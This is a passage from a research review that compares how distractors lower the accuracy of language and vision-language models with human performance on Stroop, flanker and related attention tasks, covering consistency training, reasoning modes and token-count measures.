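Blocking the direct route to the answer repaired only 3% of the errors, while blocking the route through the text repaired nearly half. The model seems to mix information from the wrong pictures into its representation of the question and then answer from that. The 3% figure also suggests that few of these errors were so finely balanced that any disturbance would correct them.

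Since these models wrote no reasoning, visual distraction doesn't require a written chain of thought. Written reasoning could still add to the problem, as Sun and colleagues argue. Comparing models that reason in writing with models that reason without it could test this. In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe a way to train a model to reason without writing, by passing as few as three hidden vectors back to itself in place of written steps. They developed it partly because early mistakes in a long written chain can spread to later steps. But a hidden vector could also carry information about a distractor forward.

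### Training for the same answer with and without distractors

Huynh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answers whether or not extra images were present. For each question, the model produces a probability for every answer option, once with the right picture alone (*p*₀) and once with *N* extra images (*p*_N). The training minimises

L = L_answer + λ × the average of KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*_N) over *N* = 1, 2, 4 and 8

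where L_answer is the ordinary penalty for giving a low probability to the right answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much consistency counts.

The researchers scored the trained models with a strict measure, under which an answer counts only if the model gets it right for every rotation of the options. The scores, in percent, are averages over the five question sets:

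| Training | No extra images | Five extra images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 51.4 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with extra images | 72.0 | 64.1 | 7.9 |
| With consistency, λ = 0.1 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 9.9 |
| With consistency, λ = 1 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 7.8 |

The reported gain of 16 points is the difference between the first row and the last. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and images provides nearly 13 of those points. The consistency term adds about 3, but it adds about as much on questions with no extra images, so the accuracy drop caused by extra images is the same with and without it. The model learned to ignore extra images by practicing with them, and the consistency term improved its question answering in general. The shift in attention is consistent with this, since the question's words drew less on the wrong pictures after either kind of training. The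 result is also slightly inflated by the choice of λ = 1, which scored best of the four values the researchers tried on these same tests.

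## People and models on the same attention tasks

Few of the experiments on models described so far also tested people on the same problems. To compare models with people, several research groups have adapted the Stroop and flanker tasks, which psychologists have used in laboratories for decades. Distractors worsen the performance of both people and models on these tasks, but many models lose far more accuracy. Reasoning before answering removed most of that loss on the flanker task in the two models for which there are figures. However, no published study seems to have given people and reasoning models the same problems with and without distractors.

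### Turning the tasks into text

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, such as RED printed in blue. Adults read so automatically that "red" comes to mind before the right answer, "blue". In the flanker task, people respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours. Psychologists call a trial congruent when everything on the screen suggests the same answer and incongruent when something conflicts.

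People are slower and slightly less accurate on conflicting trials. Language models have no comparable response time, so researchers mostly compare accuracy. Accuracy alone understates the effect of conflict on people, who avoid many errors by slowing down.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 13 psychological tasks as text, including the flanker and Stroop tasks. Their flanker task uses typed arrows. Their Stroop task replaces the ink with a written colour label, which the model must report while ignoring the word. This removes much of what makes the task hard for people, because the label and the word are both text. A person who took the text version without a time limit would probably make almost no mistakes. Hou and colleagues didn't test people on it, and took their human scores from earlier studies of the ordinary timed tasks.

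### Stroop and flanker scores for 54 models

The 54 open-weight models range from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. On the Stroop task, people's accuracy fell 5.1 points, from 97.6% on matching trials to 92.5% on conflicting ones. The models' average fell 37.1 points, from 92.6% to 55.5%. Relative robustness, which is accuracy on conflicting trials divided by accuracy on matching trials, was 0.95 for people and 0.60 for models.

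Models and people also differed in the kinds of errors they made. On conflicting trials, models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, which accounted for about 84% of their errors. People did so 4.2% of the time, which accounted for a little over half of their errors.

The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better. Their average drop was only 4.3 points larger than people's (95% interval from 3.1 points smaller to 14.2 points larger), and only three of the nine had a larger drop than people. However, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and interference across all 54 models.

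On the flanker task, conflict raised the error rate by 5.9 points in people and 12.5 in models, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that models resist flankers, because only 18 of the 54 models scored reliably above chance even when all the arrows pointed the same way. The accuracy of those 18 fell by about 38 points when the arrows conflicted. The published averages imply that the other 36 had no average drop, which is what guessing or always giving the same answer would produce.

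The figure for the 18 models could include models that did not understand the task. A model that always reports the neighbouring arrows would qualify for this group, because it gets every matching row right and every conflicting row wrong.

Only three of the 54 models (Qwen3 4B and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1) reasoned before answering. Hou and colleagues don't report separate Stroop or flanker scores for them, but do report their performance on the *2-back task*, in which the solver sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. A *lure* is a letter that matches one in a nearby but wrong position. People said "match" 36.7 points more often for true matches than for lures, and models only 4.8 points more often. Only the three reasoning models distinguished true matches from lures better than people did. But models could count back through the earlier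 letters, which stayed in the prompt, while people had to remember them.

### Flanker strings with and without reasoning

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, built a flanker task from strings of letters. The model gives one answer if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V, so XXCXX is a matching string and BBCBB a conflicting one. They tested six models on 32 strings, each with 30 versions of the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on matching strings but only about 40–60% on conflicting ones. In published studies of the original task, people score about 93–96% on conflicting strings.

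Guessing between two possible answers would also score about 40–60%, but models that only guessed would have failed on the matching strings too. A model that finds the middle letter about half the time and otherwise answers according to the letters around it would produce both results. De Langis and colleagues note that the models may also have had trouble with the idea of a centre, which is a different problem from being unable to ignore the other letters.

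They left out reasoning models on purpose, because the human versions of these tasks demand quick answers that leave no time for deliberate thought. A year later they included some. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, report these scores, in percent:

| Model | Matching strings | Conflicting strings | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4 | 47.1 | 47.3 |
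| The same, trained on R1's outputs | 97.7 | 91.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning off | 91.7 | 63.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning on | 99.4 | 98.5 | 0.9 |

The Qwen comparison is the better evidence because it seems to test the same model with reasoning on and off. The paper's table lists the model as Qwen2, but the text refers to Qwen3, which has a switch for reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen scored higher on conflicting strings than people usually do, although people have to answer in about half a second.

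The models don't seem to reach their answers the way people do. People take longer over conflicting strings than over easy ones, in which any letter gives the right answer, but the models' chains of thought were equally long for both, typically several hundred tokens. De Langis and colleagues see this as a failure to take advantage of the easy strings. It could also mean that the models were following a fixed routine, such as listing the letters and counting to the middle, which takes the same number of steps whatever the neighbouring letters are. Some of the length was wasted, as when one model considered whether "middle" might mean the third letter of the string instead of the exact centre.

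Reasoning helped much less with a card-sorting task in which the solver has to abandon a rule once it stops working. Qwen3-8B sorted between 22% and 53% of the cards correctly, depending on the prompt, compared with 77% for healthy adults. Its chains of thought often reached the 30,000-token limit before it gave an answer.

### Long lists of coloured words

Vision-language models can take the Stroop task in its usual form, with coloured words in a picture. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026), Patel, Wang and Fan found that leading models failed the task as the list of words grew longer. According to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with 5 conflicting words, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate through 20 words but scored 24% with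 40. When lists mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell to nearly zero.

Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports lower scores of 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude on forty conflicting words. Those figures may come from the mixed lists.

The control conditions rule out some simpler explanations. The models read the words almost perfectly in lists of any length, so they could keep their place. They also named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly, so they could see the colours. They failed only when naming the colour of a word that spelled a different colour. Neuroscience News reports that people can stay accurate on long lists, but it gives no human scores for them.

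Models sometimes recognised a test or its distractor and still made mistakes. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, describes a January 2025 conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, without any instructions. It identified the Stroop task and tried to do it, but got only seven of the ten right. Similarly, GPT-3.5-Turbo could name the irrelevant sentence in maths problems it had answered incorrectly.

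GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 reportedly gave similar results, but these are weak evidence about reasoning models because no details were published of how much the models reasoned first. The setting probably matters a great deal. Patel told Dolan that some models sometimes write code for the task, and tend to solve it perfectly when they do. He thinks using code or a chain of thought avoids the test, much as people can cheat by blurring their vision so they can't read the words.

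That rule is fair for testing whether a solver can suppress an automatic response. It would be too strict for the maths problems in earlier sections, where a teacher hopes pupils will stop to work out whether a number matters. The Stroop results are therefore evidence mainly about models that answer at once and about the closest thing to *not noticing* a distractor, and less about *noticing and setting aside*.

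### The same effect with different errors

Hou and colleagues conclude from their 13 tasks that a model that shows an effect in the same direction as people doesn't necessarily make the same errors or work in the same way. Their clearest example is the 2-back task. Both people and models wrongly accepted lures more often than ordinary letters, but models also wrongly accepted 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people. Most of the models were therefore doing badly on the whole task, not just on the lures.

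Models that repeat digits well also tend to do well on the Stroop task (a correlation of 0.44), while in people the two are almost unrelated (0.06). Much of the variation in models' scores across all the tasks follows model size, so both scores may partly measure a model's general ability.

In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision-language models on 4,410 picture questions. Some were Stroop and flanker tasks, but most showed a photograph with a label on it, such as a tennis racket marked "skateboard". Accuracy was lower when the label or another distractor conflicted with the answer, and larger models generally handled these conflicts better.

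On the hardest conflicting questions, larger models scored below chance while smaller ones scored at chance. People show a similar dip when they must answer very quickly, and recover when they have more time. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a model's parameter count as a counterpart to human processing time, and conclude that human-like control has emerged in these models.

The dip suggests that the larger models were misled rather than just guessing, but it is weaker evidence that they resolve the conflict as people do. Any system that learns to read before it learns to follow the instruction reliably would show a dip, because a word can mislead only a solver that can read it. The human curve also describes what happens during a single response, while the models' curve compares separate systems with different training.

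Specific patterns of behavior are a better test of whether models resemble people than another drop in accuracy. One such pattern is *conflict adaptation*, in which people do better on a conflicting trial when the previous trial was also conflicting. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on a series of Stroop trials, and most behaved in a way consistent with conflict adaptation. This match doesn't establish that people and models share a mechanism.

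### Reasoning tokens and response times

The number of tokens in a reasoning model's chain of thought is a rough substitute for response time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) correlates the number of reasoning tokens a model used on each problem with people's average response time, using multiple-choice problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts. Longer problems take longer to read (the correlation between length and response time was 0.67), so the study first removed the effect of length from both measures. A correlation remained, and for GPT-OSS-120B it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

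Letting a model reason more doesn't necessarily make it more like people in this respect. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the match between token counts and human effort stayed about the same when the reasoning budget changed, but it covers only two models, both from the GPT-OSS family. It also cautions that token count is a coarse measure of a model's computation. Researchers still disagree about what such matches mean. An earlier study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, drew several published criticisms, and its defenders replied that the match can be informative even if the written steps don't reflect how the model actually reaches its answer.

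These correlations don't show that distractors affect people and models alike. Problems with more steps take people more time and models more tokens, so response times and token counts can rise together across a set of problems even if an irrelevant detail delays only people. In the flanker experiment, conflicting letters did not lengthen the models' chains of thought. To measure a distractor's effect, researchers would have to compare how much time it adds for people with how many tokens it adds for a model on the same problem.

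### Predictions about people

Gupta and colleagues, whose CogLoadBench places a target problem among others, come closest to setting up such a comparison. They state what they expect each of their five changes to do to people, based on earlier psychological studies:

| Change to the prompt | Prediction for people |
|---|---|
| More irrelevant problems | Lower accuracy and slower answers, getting worse with each addition |
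| Irrelevant problems on the target's subject | More errors, possibly including answers taken from the wrong problem |
| A second task | Slower answers, and perhaps lower accuracy |
| Shuffled statements | Slower answers, especially with statements from different problems mixed together |
| Vague references instead of names | Slower answers and more errors |

They tested none of these predictions and leave the human experiment to future work. Some of the predictions also go beyond the earlier findings. The first relies on Harp and Mayer's experiments with seductive details, which measured what students learned from a passage, not whether they could find and solve one problem among many. A person could read the question at the end of the prompt, "How many scones does Julia have now?", look for Julia's name, and skip most of the other problems. Extra problems might then slow people down but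 barely reduce their accuracy.

The second prediction would be especially useful to test, because the models' results didn't consistently match it. Similar distractors lowered their accuracy on maths problems and analogies but not on chains of substances. If people made more errors on all three, they would differ from the models in a way that an average drop in accuracy might not show.
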